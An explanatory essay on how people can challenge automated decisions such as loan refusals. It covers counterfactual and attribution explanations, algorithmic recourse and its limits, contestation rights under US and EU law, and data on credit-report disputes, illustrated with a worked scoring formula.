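# Challenging automated decisions: explanation, feedback, human review and recourse

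## What happens when someone disagrees with an automated decision

An automated decision is one that software makes, or largely makes, about a person using data about them. Banks use such software to refuse loans, and employers use it to rank job applicants. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital-rights group, also lists landlords, courts, government agencies, insurers, police and social media platforms as users in *Algorithmic Decision Making* (2026). Some of these decisions are wrong, and others only seem wrong to the people who receive them. Recourse is any way for these people to get a decision changed or its harm repaired. Which kind of recourse will work depends on what the person disagrees with and who can do something about it.

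### The parties and the three arrangements

The decision subject is the person the decision is about. The deployer is the organisation that uses the system to make or guide decisions, such as a bank, an employer or a benefits agency. The developer builds the system. The developer and deployer may be the same organisation, but if a bank buys its model from a specialist firm, the staff who answer an applicant's letter may know very little about how the model works. A reviewer re-examines one decision and has the power to change it. An auditor examines the system across many decisions and usually has no power over any single one. An adverse decision denies, ends or worsens something the decision subject wants or has.

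Organizations divide decisions between software and staff in three ways. The system may decide alone, as when a website refuses a loan within seconds. It may make a recommendation to an employee, who then decides. Or it may decide first, with a person later checking either a sample of cases or only those that draw complaints.

The human's role in a decision affects what the decision subject has to prove. The philosophers Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, restrict their analysis to full automation, because when a human has the final say, the decision subject must also find out what that human did with the recommendation. A loan officer can misuse a sound score or make up for a bad one, so an applicant who shows that the score was wrong has not yet shown that the refusal was wrong. When a person checks decisions only after complaints,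 errors that nobody complains about never reach a human.

### A loan refusal

An invented lender will serve as the running example. It scores every applicant with one formula:

Score = 2 × income − 3 × missed payments − 1 × debt

Income and debt are in units of €10,000, and the lender approves anyone who scores 4 or more. One applicant earns €30,000, owes €10,000 and has missed one payment. Her score is 6 − 3 − 1 = 2, and the lender refuses her.

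Income, missed payments and debt are the model's features, the information it uses about a person. The lender uses them to predict repayment, which nobody can observe on the day of the application. The predictions are imperfect, so any cut-off turns away some people who would have repaid and approves some who will not. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (Freiesleben, Meding and König, 2026) treats the choice of cut-off as an ethical decision about how much of this risk to accept. Real credit models are far more complicated than three terms and a threshold, but they also have inputs, weights, a list of what counts and a cut-off, and a person can disagree with any of these.

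### Four kinds of disagreement

When the applicant says the refusal was wrong, she could mean at least four things. The legal scholar Bayamlıoğlu (2018), in *On the Possibility of Normative Contestation of Automated Data-Driven Decisions*, gives a similar list of what someone needs to know to challenge a decision: the input data, the norms built into the system's inferences and decisions, the decision's context and implications, and who is accountable for it.

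She may mean that the facts are wrong. Suppose the missed payment belongs to another woman with the same name, a mix-up that Freiesleben and colleagues count among the ordinary errors of data collection. Without the missed payment, she scores 5 and gets the loan. The remedy is to correct the record and run the model again, which doesn't require anyone to doubt the model. Huang and Grote describe a similar case in which a bank refuses Aisha a mortgage because her debt-to-income ratio is too high, but the figure on file may be out of date. They propose that the bank show applicants the record and ask whether it is right.

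Even if the facts are right, the model may still score people like her wrongly. Perhaps one missed payment predicts much less trouble than a weight of 3 implies. Suppose a second formula, just as accurate on the lender's past customers, gives missed payments a weight of 1. Under that formula she scores 6 − 1 − 1 = 4, and the lender approves. Equally accurate models can give the same person different decisions, which researchers call predictive multiplicity. Freiesleben and colleagues argue that such a disagreement is itself a ground for challenge, unless the deployer has good reason to think its own model is better. The remedy is to test the model on people like her, correct it if it fails, and then decide her case again, along with those of others affected by the same fault. She can do little of this herself, because the evidence is in other people's records. The lender's evidence is also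 incomplete, because it never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid.

A different complaint is that the formula left out a relevant circumstance. Suppose she missed the payment during a month in hospital and paid in full as soon as she came home. The record is accurate, and the weight of 3 may be right for people with one missed payment as a group, but the formula has no term for hospital stays. She needs someone who will look at evidence from outside the formula and has the authority to depart from the score. Freiesleben and colleagues compare this to the case of a student whose professor accuses her of cheating. She can bring drafts, handwritten notes or a version history, and a human judge can take them into account although no checklist mentioned them.

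The distinction between a faulty model and a circumstance it doesn't account for is not always sharp. Huang and Grote imagine Yaojun, a vegan whom a hospital's model predicts to be at high risk of chronic fatigue. Linking veganism to fatigue is reasonable because vegan diets tend to be low in iron, but Yaojun has thalassemia, a blood disorder whose patients tend to have too much iron. The model could be described as generalising badly to him or as lacking a fact about him. If the hospital added the diagnosis as a feature, his plea for individual attention would lead to an improvement in the model.

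Lastly, she may accept every fact and every prediction but think the rule itself is unjust. The formula lets one missed payment cancel out €15,000 of income. She might think it wrong to treat a single lapse so harshly, however well it predicts default, or think that a cut-off of 4 turns away too many people who would repay. Freiesleben and colleagues set such disputes aside because they judge deployers by the deployers' own principles, which are what she is disputing. A reviewer who applies the same rule to the same facts will get 2 again. The remedy is to change the rule, which the lender's management, a regulator, a court or a legislature has the power to do.

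An individual can sometimes win on this ground too, if the law already forbids the rule. Huang and Grote discuss Kyle Behm, a job applicant with bipolar disorder, whose case led to a discrimination lawsuit over personality tests that screened out people with certain mental health conditions. An applicant in that position can demand that the employer revoke the rejection, without waiting for hiring practices to be reformed.

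The same refusal letter can lead to any of the four complaints, and the applicant may not know which one she has. *Beyond Explanation* (Stewart, 2026) describes a woman whom a lender refuses for "insufficient credit history and high debt-to-income ratio". She knows the lender's stated reasons, but she still cannot check whether it assessed her data accurately, test whether a change would alter the result, or compare her treatment with that of similar applicants.

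### Two common types of explanation

A counterfactual explanation states how the inputs would have had to differ for the decision to differ. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed giving one with every automated decision. In their sample explanation, a person with an income of £30,000 is told that £45,000 would have secured the loan. The deployer can find a counterfactual by running the model on altered inputs until the output changes, without disclosing or even understanding how the model works. The applicant in the example has several counterfactuals. With an income of €40,000 she would score exactly 4, and with no missed payment she would score 5. Clearing her debt would bring her only to 3, which is not enough. Wachter and colleagues prefer the smallest change in principle, but it is not obvious whether €10,000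 of income is a smaller change than one missed payment. They accept that a varied set of counterfactuals will often be more informative than the single closest one.

She can also use these counterfactuals for different purposes. The one about income is advice on what to change about herself to get a different decision later, which researchers call algorithmic recourse. The one about the missed payment is useless as advice because she cannot change the past. But if she never missed a payment, it reveals the error and gives her a reason to challenge the refusal. Challenging a past decision as wrong and asking for it to be overturned is called contestation. Huang and Grote distinguish recourse from contestation by whether the person wants to change a future decision or a past one.

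Feature attribution, the other common type, reports how much each feature moved the model's output and in which direction. For the loan formula, this is simple arithmetic. Income added 6 points, the missed payment took away 3 and the debt took away 1. Most models are harder to break down into separate contributions. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, a method that approximates them. LIME generates many altered copies of the case and runs the model on each one. It then fits a simple weighted sum to the results, counting the copies closest to the original most heavily and using only a few features. The weights in that sum are the explanation. In the paper's illustration, a model predicts flu, and LIME lists sneezing and headache as evidence for the prediction and the absence of fatigue as evidence against it, so that a doctor can judge whether the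 reasoning is sound.

Applied to the lender's score, LIME would recover the weights 2, −3 and −1, because the formula has the same slope everywhere. With a more complicated model, the weights hold only for cases close to the one being explained, and Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that if the model curves sharply even there, no explanation this simple may be faithful to it. Attribution can still expose reasons that nobody would defend. Ribeiro and colleagues found that a classifier that sorted online posts into Christian and atheist ones with 94 percent accuracy relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have no connection to Christianity or atheism. But neither an attribution nor a counterfactual about the lender's model can include the applicant's stay in hospital, since both describe only the model's features.

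### Where the legal rights came from

Rights to learn the reasons for a refusal are older than machine learning. The US Congress passed the Fair Credit Reporting Act in 1970, when lenders were relying on files that credit bureaus kept about consumers. A lender, insurer or employer that turned somebody down even partly because of such a file had to tell the person so and name the bureau. The person could then dispute the entry with the bureau, but the Act offered little remedy for anything other than wrong facts. If the bureau's reinvestigation did not settle the dispute, the person could add a short statement to the file, which the bureau could limit to a hundred words if it helped write it.

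Six years later, the US Congress's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act Amendments of 1976* (1976) entitled every applicant who suffered an adverse action to a statement of the "specific reasons" for it. The amendments already addressed statistical scoring: lenders could consider age in a scoring system only if the system was "demonstrably and statistically sound". Under the regulation that implements the law, it is not enough to state that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score. The lender in the example would therefore have to mention the missed payment, not just tell its applicant that she scored 2. However, the amendments did not require lenders to reconsider their decisions.

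The European Union's Data Protection Directive of 1995 required member states to give people a right not to be subject to significant decisions based solely on automated evaluation of things like their creditworthiness, conduct or performance at work. One exception allowed a company to automate a decision about a contract if it granted the person's request or provided safeguards, such as a chance for the person to give their point of view. The directive also required member states to let people learn the "logic involved" in such decisions and have inaccurate data corrected.

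The EU adopted the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) in 2016, and it took effect in 2018. Its Article 22, *Automated individual decision-making, including profiling*, carried over the directive's rule and added express rights to human intervention and to contest the decision. Whether the GDPR also contains a right to an explanation was long disputed, and Wachter and colleagues argued that it contains no legally binding one. Like the earlier rule, Article 22 covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so a decision subject's rights can depend on whether the deployer lets the system decide or only recommend.

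### Five views and three questions of fact

People who agree that decision subjects need some recourse disagree about its form. Many computer scientists have worked on telling people what to change so that their next application succeeds. Others object that this accepts the refusal, and argue that people should be able to show that the decision was wrong and have it overturned. A more ambitious proposal is to show people the model's reasons and use their corrections to update the model. Some favor human review, in which a person with the authority to change the outcome looks at the case afresh. Others think that individuals are badly placed to find a system's faults, and that auditors, regulators and other institutions should do the checking.

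This disagreement is partly about values, but much of it depends on three factual questions. The first is whether explanations help people recognise a wrong decision. Advice, challenges and corrections are less useful if people cannot tell a good decision from a bad one. The second is whether human reviewers catch the system's errors or mostly approve what it produced. The third is who appeals and how often appeals succeed. If most people with a good case never appeal, individual rights will leave most errors uncorrected, however fair the hearings are.

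## The view that people should be told what to change

Someone refused a loan may care more about getting it than about whether the refusal was fair. Algorithmic recourse tells her what to change to be approved, without her having to prove, or the lender having to admit, that the refusal was a mistake.

### Why people need to know what would reverse a decision

Venkatasubramanian and Alfano (2020), in *The philosophical basis of algorithmic recourse*, base their case for recourse on planning. Someone may need a loan to buy a car, the car to reach a better-paid job, and the job to support a family, so a refusal disrupts the later steps too. They cite a New Jersey study of drivers whose licences the state had suspended, in which 42 percent said they had lost their jobs, and 45 percent of those who lost a job could not find another.

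A person can plan around a setback like this only if she knows what would reverse it. Venkatasubramanian and Alfano draw on the philosopher Philip Pettit, who points out that we expect a friend to stand by us if things go badly, as well as to favour us today. They argue that, similarly, people have recourse when they can count on reversing harmful decisions across the many ways their lives might go, so one lucky reversal is not enough. They add that recourse can be defended on grounds of dignity instead of benefits, because Kantian accounts of dignity rest on the capacity to choose goals and direct one's own life, which takes the same kind of planning.

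Sullivan and Verreault-Julien (2022), in *From Explanation to Recommendation*, reach a similar conclusion using the capability approach, which judges how well people are doing by the options really open to them. By that standard, advice is useful only if the person could act on it, and offering several options is better than offering one.

### Finding the cheapest change

Wachter and colleagues had already turned the search for a counterfactual into a calculation. It finds altered inputs x′ that make this sum as small as possible:

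λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here f is the model, y′ is the output the person wants, and d is the distance between the altered inputs and the real ones, x. The first term penalises outputs that miss the target, and the search raises λ until the output is close enough. For the distance, Wachter and colleagues suggest dividing the change in each feature by how much that feature usually varies, then adding up the results.

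The results depend heavily on how distance is measured. They tried the method on a small neural network that predicted law students' first-year grades from race, earlier grades and an entrance exam. With ordinary squared distance, which ignores the features' different scales, the search produced a counterfactual in which a student's earlier grade average rose from 2.7 to 8.4. Adjusting for scale fixed this. But the counterfactuals for the two black students in the example still changed their race to white as well as raising their exam scores. This is good evidence that the model is biased, but it is useless as advice because the students cannot change their race.

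Ustun, Spangher and Liu (2018), in *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification*, therefore put limits on what may change. They state the problem like this:

minimise cost(a; x)
subject to f(x + a) = +1 and a ∈ A(x)

The list x holds the person's current features, a holds the change to each, and +1 stands for approval. A(x) is the set of changes she could make. It excludes any change of race, and it includes gaining a doctorate but not losing one. The cost is zero if she changes nothing, and it never falls as the change gets larger.

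Under the lender's formula, the applicant scores 2 and needs 4. She cannot undo her missed payment, but she can raise her income by i and repay r of her debt, both measured in units of €10,000. Each unit of income adds two points and each unit of repayment adds one, so 2i + r must be at least 2. She owes only €10,000, so r cannot exceed 1. If earning another €10,000 takes as much effort as repaying €10,000, her total effort is i + r, and she minimizes it by earning €10,000 more and leaving the debt alone.

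| Change | New score | Cost if income and repayment are equally hard | Cost if income is three times as hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earn €10,000 more | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| Clear the debt | 3 | Not enough | Not enough |
| Clear the debt and earn €5,000 more | 4 | 1.5 | 2.5 |

The combined plan takes less effort once raising income is more than twice as hard as repaying debt. A lender that minimised the largest single change instead of the total would recommend raising income and reducing debt by about €6,700 each. The applicant and the formula are the same in every case, so the recommendations differ only because of the assumption about effort.

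Now suppose she lives on a fixed pension. Then i must be 0, no repayment brings her above 3, and the problem has no solution. Ustun and colleagues consider being able to prove this a major advantage of their method, because a workable change may still exist when an ordinary search finds nothing. Their software returned either the easiest change or a proof that none was possible in under a tenth of a second. The method can provide this proof only for linear models, where the score is a weighted sum, as it is here.

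They measure effort in percentiles of the population. In the version they use for advice, moving from the 90th to the 95th percentile of income counts as harder than moving from the 50th to the 55th. They also recommend giving people a list of alternatives, each changing a different combination of features, such as closing two credit cards or cutting a debt from $3,250 to $1,000.

The same calculation can show that a model leaves some people with no way to change its decision. Ustun and colleagues trained a series of models on the records of 30,000 credit card holders, varying a setting that controls how many features the model keeps. Accuracy hardly changed, but under the models with few features, some people could do nothing to get approved. Among those who could, the median smallest sufficient change rose from 20 percentiles to 39. The people who could do nothing were held back by a feature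 that recorded whether someone had *ever* defaulted. A lender could replace it with one that records only recent defaults, so that old defaults would stop counting. Perhaps the best practical argument for algorithmic recourse is that a developer who checks for such problems may be able to give everyone a way to get approved with almost no loss of accuracy.

### When one change brings others with it

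The discussion so far has assumed that an applicant can change one feature without affecting the others, but a pay rise usually also means more savings or less debt. Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse*, give the example of someone with a salary of $75,000 and $25,000 in the bank. The lender approves anyone whose salary plus five times their bank balance is at least $225,000, and this person's total is $200,000. To qualify by changing only one figure, they would need a salary of $100,000 or a balance of $30,000. But if people in this position save 30 percent of their salary, a rise to $85,000 also adds $3,000 to the balance, which brings the total to $225,000 (85,000 + 5 × 28,000).

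Karimi and colleagues find such plans by replacing x + a with a prediction of the person's features after she acts. The prediction comes from a causal model, a set of equations for how each feature depends on the others. The method first works out what the equations leave unexplained in her case, such as an inheritance in her bank account. It then sets the feature she acts on to its new value and recalculates everything that depends on it, keeping the unexplained part fixed. If the applicant in the loan example would put half of any extra income towards her debt, each unit of income would bring her 2.5 points instead of 2. She would then need €8,000 of extra income instead of €10,000, as long as the lender waited for her to make the repayments.

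Karimi and colleagues used German credit data to compare advice that accounts for causes with advice that ignores them, for 50 people whom a model had rated as bad risks. The advice that ignored causes required 39 percent more effort on average when the model was a logistic regression and 65 percent more when it was a decision tree. Under that advice, one 32-year-old man would have had to wait six years, whereas under the causal advice he would have had to wait one year and borrow $800 less. These results depend on causal equations that the researchers estimated with simple regressions, and on a measure of effort that weights waiting heavily.

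One objection is that nobody has the true causal model of an applicant's finances. Karimi and colleagues reply that advice without a causal model assumes that no feature affects any other, which is usually false. That is a fair criticism of other recourse methods, but it does not make the lender's equations right. Plečko, Wang and Bareinboim (2026), in *Causal Algorithmic Recourse*, question another assumption, that whatever the data do not show about a person, such as her health or her employer's prospects, stays the same until she reapplies. They model recourse as repeated decisions about one person, with some hidden conditions persisting and others changing. They show how to estimate the effects of a person's actions using records of the same people before and after they act, which lenders would have to start keeping.

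### Learning what a change costs this person

A lender cannot learn from causal equations or population percentiles how hard a change is for a particular applicant. Venkatasubramanian and Alfano observe that some students find it easier to improve an admissions test score and others to raise their grades, and that the university usually cannot tell which students are which. Advice based on average effort suits the majority but fails people in unusual circumstances. *From Universal to Individualized Actionability* (2026) separates hard limits on what a particular person can do, such as being unable to work longer hours because she looks after a parent, from soft ones, such as disliking overtime. *Explanations-Driven Active Feature Acquisition for Algorithmic Recourse* (2026) points out that people can also prefer some actions to others.

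An interactive system would learn these things by asking. In the loan example, it would only need to ask whether she would rather earn €10,000 more, or earn €5,000 more and pay off her debt. If the effort of each change is proportional to its size and the efforts add up, one of these two plans always requires the least effort of any plan, so her answer determines which to recommend. With more features, the system would ask her to make a series of such comparisons, discard estimates of her effort that conflict with her answers, and stop when one plan requires the least effort under all the remaining estimates.

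Venkatasubramanian and Alfano warn that estimating how hard a change would be for a particular person may intrude on their privacy. They suggest that lenders offer several options when they know little about the applicant. An applicant might also hesitate to tell a lender how hard she would find it to repay a debt.

### The model may change before she does

Someone advised to earn €10,000 more may need years to do it, and lenders retrain their models in the meantime. Rawal, Kamar and Lakkaraju (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse in the Wild*, measured how often advice still works after retraining. They trained a model on one set of data, generated advice for the people it turned down, and trained a second model of the same type on newer or corrected data. They then counted how many of those people the second model would still turn down if they followed all the advice.

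The share of advice that retraining invalidated ranged from none to all of it. With bail records from 1978 and 1980, retraining a logistic regression model invalidated more than 96 percent of the advice, although both versions were at least 94 percent accurate. With boosted trees on the same records, less than 1 percent failed. Boosted trees were not reliably better on other data. On corrected German credit data, retraining one type of model invalidated all the advice from one method and none from another. In a third test, Rawal and colleagues trained the first model on students in Jordan and the second on students in Kuwait, and at least 30 percent of the advice failed in every case where a method found any. That is a bigger change than most lenders would make from one year to the next, and each sample had fewer than 130 students.

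Rawal and colleagues also proved, under simplifying assumptions, that advice is more likely to fail when it asks for a smaller change. The smallest sufficient change takes a person just across the line between refusal and approval, so a small movement of the line can put her back on the wrong side. Suppose the lender retrains its formula and the weight on income falls from 2 to 1.9. The applicant who followed the advice and now earns €40,000 scores 7.6 − 3 − 1 = 3.6, so the lender refuses her again.

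Robust recourse is the technical response. The lender recommends a change that would succeed under a range of models it might plausibly adopt, rather than one that only just reaches the current threshold. If it had told her to earn €12,500 more, she would score 4.5 under the old formula and just over 4 under the new one. However, €2,500 of that increase would be unnecessary if the formula stayed the same. De Toni, Teso and colleagues also found that even robust causal methods can fail over time unless conditions stay the same, which they consider unlikely.

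A promise would protect the applicant better. Wachter and colleagues suggest that a deployer could keep the old model for people who have received advice, or agree by contract to approve them if they meet the stated terms within a certain period. Venkatasubramanian and Alfano compare this to the rule against punishing people under laws passed after they acted. In their version, advice either stays valid forever or carries an expiry date, and if the lender's standards have become more lenient, the new ones apply. A promise moves the risk of a changed model from the applicant to the lender, which controls when the model changes. But a lender will be reluctant to promise approval on terms that people can meet without becoming more likely to repay.

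### Raising the score without lowering the risk

If the applicant borrows €10,000 from her sister, pays off the bank and does not report the new loan, her score goes up by one point, but she is no more likely to repay. Researchers call this gaming, which means changing the prediction without changing the outcome it predicts. Improvement, by contrast, would make her more likely to repay.

*Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations* (König, Fokkema and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a company that screens programmers. Its model favours applicants who have a master's degree in software engineering or are active on GitHub, a website where programmers share code. A degree teaches programming, while GitHub activity is mostly a sign that someone can already program. Free tools can also fake this activity with automatic daily entries. If the company advises people to be more active and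 many of them use such tools, activity stops predicting skill. The next version of the model will then give it no weight, and those who followed the advice will have wasted their effort.

Improvement-focused recourse avoids this by recommending the easiest action that will probably make the person qualified, whereas ordinary causal recourse recommends the easiest action that will probably lead the model to approve her. Once she is qualified, an accurate model should approve her as well.

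König and colleagues compared the methods on five kinds of artificial data and on real data about college students' first-year grades. They retrained each model on a mixture of old cases and people who had followed the advice. In the college data, retraining cut the share of advice-followers the model accepted by nearly 80 percent under both counterfactual explanations and ordinary causal recourse. Under improvement-focused recourse, the share did not fall in any setting. König and colleagues designed the experiment so that gaming the model took less effort than improving, so it shows how badly ordinary advice can fail when gaming is easier, but does not estimate how often that is the case.

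Even sound advice can stop working when many people follow it. In another of König and colleagues' examples, most of the people the company rejects work poorly on their own. If they all earn degrees, the average degree-holder becomes less able. Once such people make up a fifth of the data, the retrained model rejects everybody with their profile, including those it used to accept. König and colleagues prove that this cannot happen if neither the model nor the advice relies on mere signs of skill, but dropping those signs may make the model much less accurate.

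*The Role of Causality in Algorithmic Recourse* (2026) describes a cycle in which advice targets only the prediction, models lose accuracy, developers redesign them, and the advice has to change again. However, gaming is not always the applicant's fault. Venkatasubramanian and Alfano mention a hiring tool that rewarded applicants named Jared, and a black job-seeker who changes his name so that employers will take his CV seriously. The name has nothing to do with the work, but the screening is unfair, and they think the manipulation may be justified.

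### When there are only so many places

People who improve by following advice can still be refused when resources are limited. Suppose a lender has money for 100 loans, and exactly 100 applicants meet its cut-off score of 4. Thirty refused applicants then follow the lender's advice and raise their scores to 4. Now 130 people meet the cut-off, so the lender must raise it or choose among them in some other way, even if all thirty have become more likely to repay. Jabbari (2026), in *Algorithmic Recourse Under Competition*, shows that competition for limited loans can invalidate advice even when the scoring model never changes.

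Jabbari's remedy is to decide together who receives advice and what score the advice should aim for. In experiments, a separate target for each person could make the advice work more often, but following it took more effort. A common target generally gave a better return on that effort when a low or medium success rate was acceptable. This remedy may be the best that a lender with a fixed budget can do, but it gives up part of the moral case for recourse, because people denied advice so that it works for others lose the ability to plan that was supposed to justify recourse. Promising to honour old advice does not help either, since a lender with money for 100 loans cannot promise 130.

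### Who bears the cost

Some people must change much more than others to get approval. Ustun and colleagues trained two credit models on records from a set of 150,000 people, leaving everyone under 35 out of the data for one of them. The omission is realistic because lenders often have little data on young adults. Each model approved 10 percent of people. The median young adult had to move some feature by at least 14 percentiles to get approval under the model trained on all ages, and by at least 66 under the model trained without young adults. In a separate experiment with German data, men and women differed in how much they had to change, although the model did not use gender. The difference remained when the researchers compared people with similar predicted risk and the same true outcome.

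Figures like these may understate the problem, because the researchers decide what counts as changeable. In the test with young adults, Ustun and colleagues treated everything except age and number of dependents as changeable, including the number of past late payments. Venkatasubramanian and Alfano object to similar assumptions about debt and savings accounts. An American with a large student loan may never be able to pay it down, and an undocumented immigrant may be unable to open an account. Two changes can also be impossible to make together. A person can work overtime to pay off debts or go back to college, but probably not both.

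A deployer can reduce some of these problems by running the calculation for different groups before putting a model into use, and by asking the people affected what they can change. Venkatasubramanian and Alfano also propose a limit on the burden of the recommended changes. Above that limit, the letter would say that reversing the decision is probably too burdensome, instead of advising people to make unreasonable changes and leaving them to blame themselves when they can't. If many people's cases exceeded the limit, that would be a sign that the rules need reform.

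A deeper worry is that advice gives more work to people who have the least time and money. Venkatasubramanian and Alfano reply that recourse already exists and that privileged people have most of it, as when wealthy people pay lawyers to get parking tickets cancelled or well-connected people call in favours. They want to spread it more evenly, and see no conflict between this and reducing poverty. But nobody in these examples has to change anything about themselves, whereas a refused borrower gets a list of things to do. The deployer also writes that list, and Huang and Grote note that the deployer can use its recommendations to steer people's financial or educational choices, which some critics consider paternalistic.

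### Taking the refusal as correct

Better cost estimates and firmer promises would make the advice more useful, but they would not show whether the lender should have refused the applicant. Huang and Grote describe recourse as a cooperative arrangement in which the decision subject assumes that nothing was wrong with the decision. For Freiesleben and colleagues, recourse is for someone who would not have repaid the loan, and it should change both her chance of repaying and the lender's answer, whereas someone who would have repaid needs only the answer to change.

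Venkatasubramanian and Alfano recognize the difficulty and would put both possibilities in the same letter. It would list the changes that lead to approval, tell the applicant whom to contact if she believes her record should already reflect them, and otherwise give her a deadline for making them. This helps if the error is in one of the listed features, but the lender's method leaves missed payments off the list. If the missed payment on her file is really her namesake's, she qualified when she applied, yet the letter would tell her to earn €10,000 more. If she managed it, the lender would approve her with a score of 4, and neither of them would find out that the refusal had been a mistake.

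## The view that people should be able to show the decision was wrong

An applicant whose file contains a missed payment by someone with the same name needs a way to prove that the last decision was wrong, rather than advice about her next application. The purpose of contestation is to let her prove it.

People who contest a decision need different information from people who want advice. Huang and Grote point out that the features that advice has to leave out, such as age and race, often provide the grounds for a challenge. Their relationship with the deployer is also different when people contest a decision. A lender may lose trust or face legal claims if an applicant finds an error, so it has a reason to show her as little as possible.

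### From explanation to challenge

Kluttz, Kohli and Mulligan (2020), in *Shaping Our Tools*, argue that explanations leave people too passive. Someone who disagrees with an explanation has to go outside the system to appeal or ask for an exception. A contestable system would let people question it as they use it. They could trace a prediction back to the data behind it, try other inputs, record a disagreement and help set the threshold. The main example is a lawyer using predictive coding, which is software that picks out relevant documents in a lawsuit.

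The argument works best for professionals like this lawyer, who knows the subject and can overrule the software. A loan applicant sees one decision and has no power over it. Kluttz and colleagues also want contestable systems to serve the people the decisions are about, but an applicant first needs a right that obliges the lender to respond.

Kaminski and Urban (2021), in *The Right to Contest AI*, argue for an individual right to contest AI decisions. They model it on due process, the legal principle that people should get notice and a hearing when an authority takes something from them. Recent American proposals mostly rely on checking whole systems before they are used, and Kaminski and Urban want this right in addition to those checks.

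They classify rights to contest in two ways. A right can set precise rules, such as a 30-day deadline for the lender's reply, or a general standard, such as a duty to respond fairly. It can also focus on procedure, by guaranteeing the applicant a hearing, or on substance, by giving her grounds on which she is entitled to win. The GDPR's right to contest is closer to a general standard about procedure, since Article 22 doesn't specify how a challenge should proceed or when it should succeed.

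### Three meanings of a correct decision

Freiesleben and colleagues try to work out when a challenge should succeed. They first distinguish three decisions about the same loan applicant. Let y be 1 if she would repay the loan and 0 otherwise. Let x be the true values of her features, and p(x) the probability that someone with those features repays. The lender wants to approve only people whose probability of repaying is above a cut-off, τ. It doesn't know p, so it uses a model's estimate, p̂. It also has to apply the model to the features on file, x̃, which may differ from the true ones.

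- Normatively correct decision: approve if y = 1
- Epistemically correct decision: approve if p(x) > τ
- Actual decision: approve if p̂(x̃) > τ

A decision about a loan applicant is normatively correct if it is right about her as an individual, and epistemically correct if it is right about people with her features, given the risk the lender has chosen to take. Suppose the lender requires an 80 percent probability of repayment and her true probability is 70 percent. Refusing her is epistemically correct, although seven out of ten people in her position would have repaid. The lender wants to lend to those seven, but nobody can identify them when they apply.

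For this reason, a decision about the past is usually easier to prove normatively wrong than one about the future. A student accused of cheating either cheated or did not, and her drafts may come close to proving which. A loan applicant has not yet repaid or defaulted, so she can normally show only that she is more likely to repay than the lender thinks.

Freiesleben and colleagues hold deployers to their own principles because most disputes never reach a court, and a lender negotiating with an applicant can hardly reject the standard it claims to follow. However, this assumes the lender would want to know about its mistake. They acknowledge that the two sides' interests often conflict, and leave open who should then provide the evidence and who should mediate.

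### Why the usual explanations are not enough

People judge explanations by rules of thumb, such as that similar applicants should get the same answer or that a higher income should help. An explanation that conflicts with one of these rules can reveal a mistake in the model without showing that the decision being explained was wrong. Freiesleben and colleagues trained a decision tree on German credit data and found that it refused an applicant who asked for 1,344 but would have approved the same applicant for 1,382. Asking for more money should not make anyone a safer borrower, so the tree is wrong somewhere, but the mistake could be approving the larger loan rather than refusing the smaller one.

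They prove that the problem is general, even when the rule of thumb is correct. Their counterexamples use a single feature, x, which runs from 0 to 1. The true probability of repaying equals x and the cut-off is 0.5, so the lender should approve everyone with x above 0.5. The model's estimate instead rises to 1 at x = 0.5 and then falls back to 0, so the model approves everyone with x between 0.25 and 0.75. The table shows three kinds of explanation for this model: counterfactuals, LIME, and Anchors, which looks for a simple condition under which the model's answer almost never changes.

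| Person | Explanation | Sound rule of thumb | The model's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| x = 0.2, refused | Counterfactual: the model would approve x = 0.26 | Such similar people should get the same answer | It wrongly approves x = 0.26 |
| x = 0.6, approved | LIME: a higher x lowers the estimate | A higher x should raise the estimate | At x = 0.55 it estimates 0.9 instead of 0.55 |
| x = 0.55, approved | Anchor: the model approves everyone between 0.25 and 0.75 | Nobody below 0.5 should get approval | It wrongly approves x = 0.49 |

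In each case, the explanation reveals a real error in how the model treats people similar to the person, but the decision about the person is correct. Since most models make some errors, finding one like this is weak evidence for overturning any particular decision.

A counterfactual may still justify a second look. Huang and Grote distinguish information sufficient to trigger a review from information sufficient to overturn the decision, and they count a decision as contestable if the person has enough for a review. By that standard, the odd result about the larger loan could help the applicant. A counterfactual can be even more useful when the complaint is discrimination. If a model would have offered someone an interview had he been white, he doesn't need to show that it misjudged his ability, because the employer may not let the outcome depend on his race.

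### When the data are wrong

Freiesleben and colleagues identify three kinds of evidence that can justify reversing a decision, and the simplest is an error in the file. Once her namesake's missed payment is removed from the file, the applicant scores 5 and qualifies for the loan. If the lender accepts the correction but still refuses her, it has to deny that its model gives the right answer for people with her true features, which would undermine all its other decisions too.

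Correcting an error does not always help. If the file were instead wrong about her debt, and she owed nothing, her score would rise only to 3. Freiesleben and colleagues therefore propose what-if access, which would let her run the model on a limited number of altered inputs. She could then see which errors were worth disputing before spending weeks collecting documents. She would still have to prove the facts, and it can be hard to prove that she never missed a payment when another company holds the records.

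Credit reports are the oldest large-scale example of this kind of challenge. When someone disputes an entry under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, the credit bureau must carry out a "reasonable investigation". The National Consumer Law Center (2026), an advocacy group, lists typical errors, including debts run up by identity thieves, files that mix two people's records, and living people marked as dead. It cites a Federal Trade Commission study that found that one in five consumers had a verified error in their report and one in twenty had a serious one. Stewart puts the number of disputes at about 8 million a year among 200 million consumers. Even if each dispute came from a different person with a real error, only about a fifth of the people with errors would dispute them in a given year.

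People can also complain to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal regulator. It received just over 150,000 complaints about credit and consumer reporting in 2019 and more than five million in 2025. The 2025 complaints made up 88 percent of all complaints it received that year, according to the law firm Orrick's *CFPB reports complaint volume doubled in 2025* (2026).

The chance that a complaint succeeds has varied widely. The ABA Banking Journal (2022) reported that the three largest credit bureaus said they gave relief, such as a changed entry, in 25 percent of complaints in 2019 but in less than 2 percent in 2021. The rate rose again after the regulator criticised them, according to the journal. ProPublica found that by October 2025 TransUnion was giving relief about half as often as before, and that Experian had also cut back sharply.

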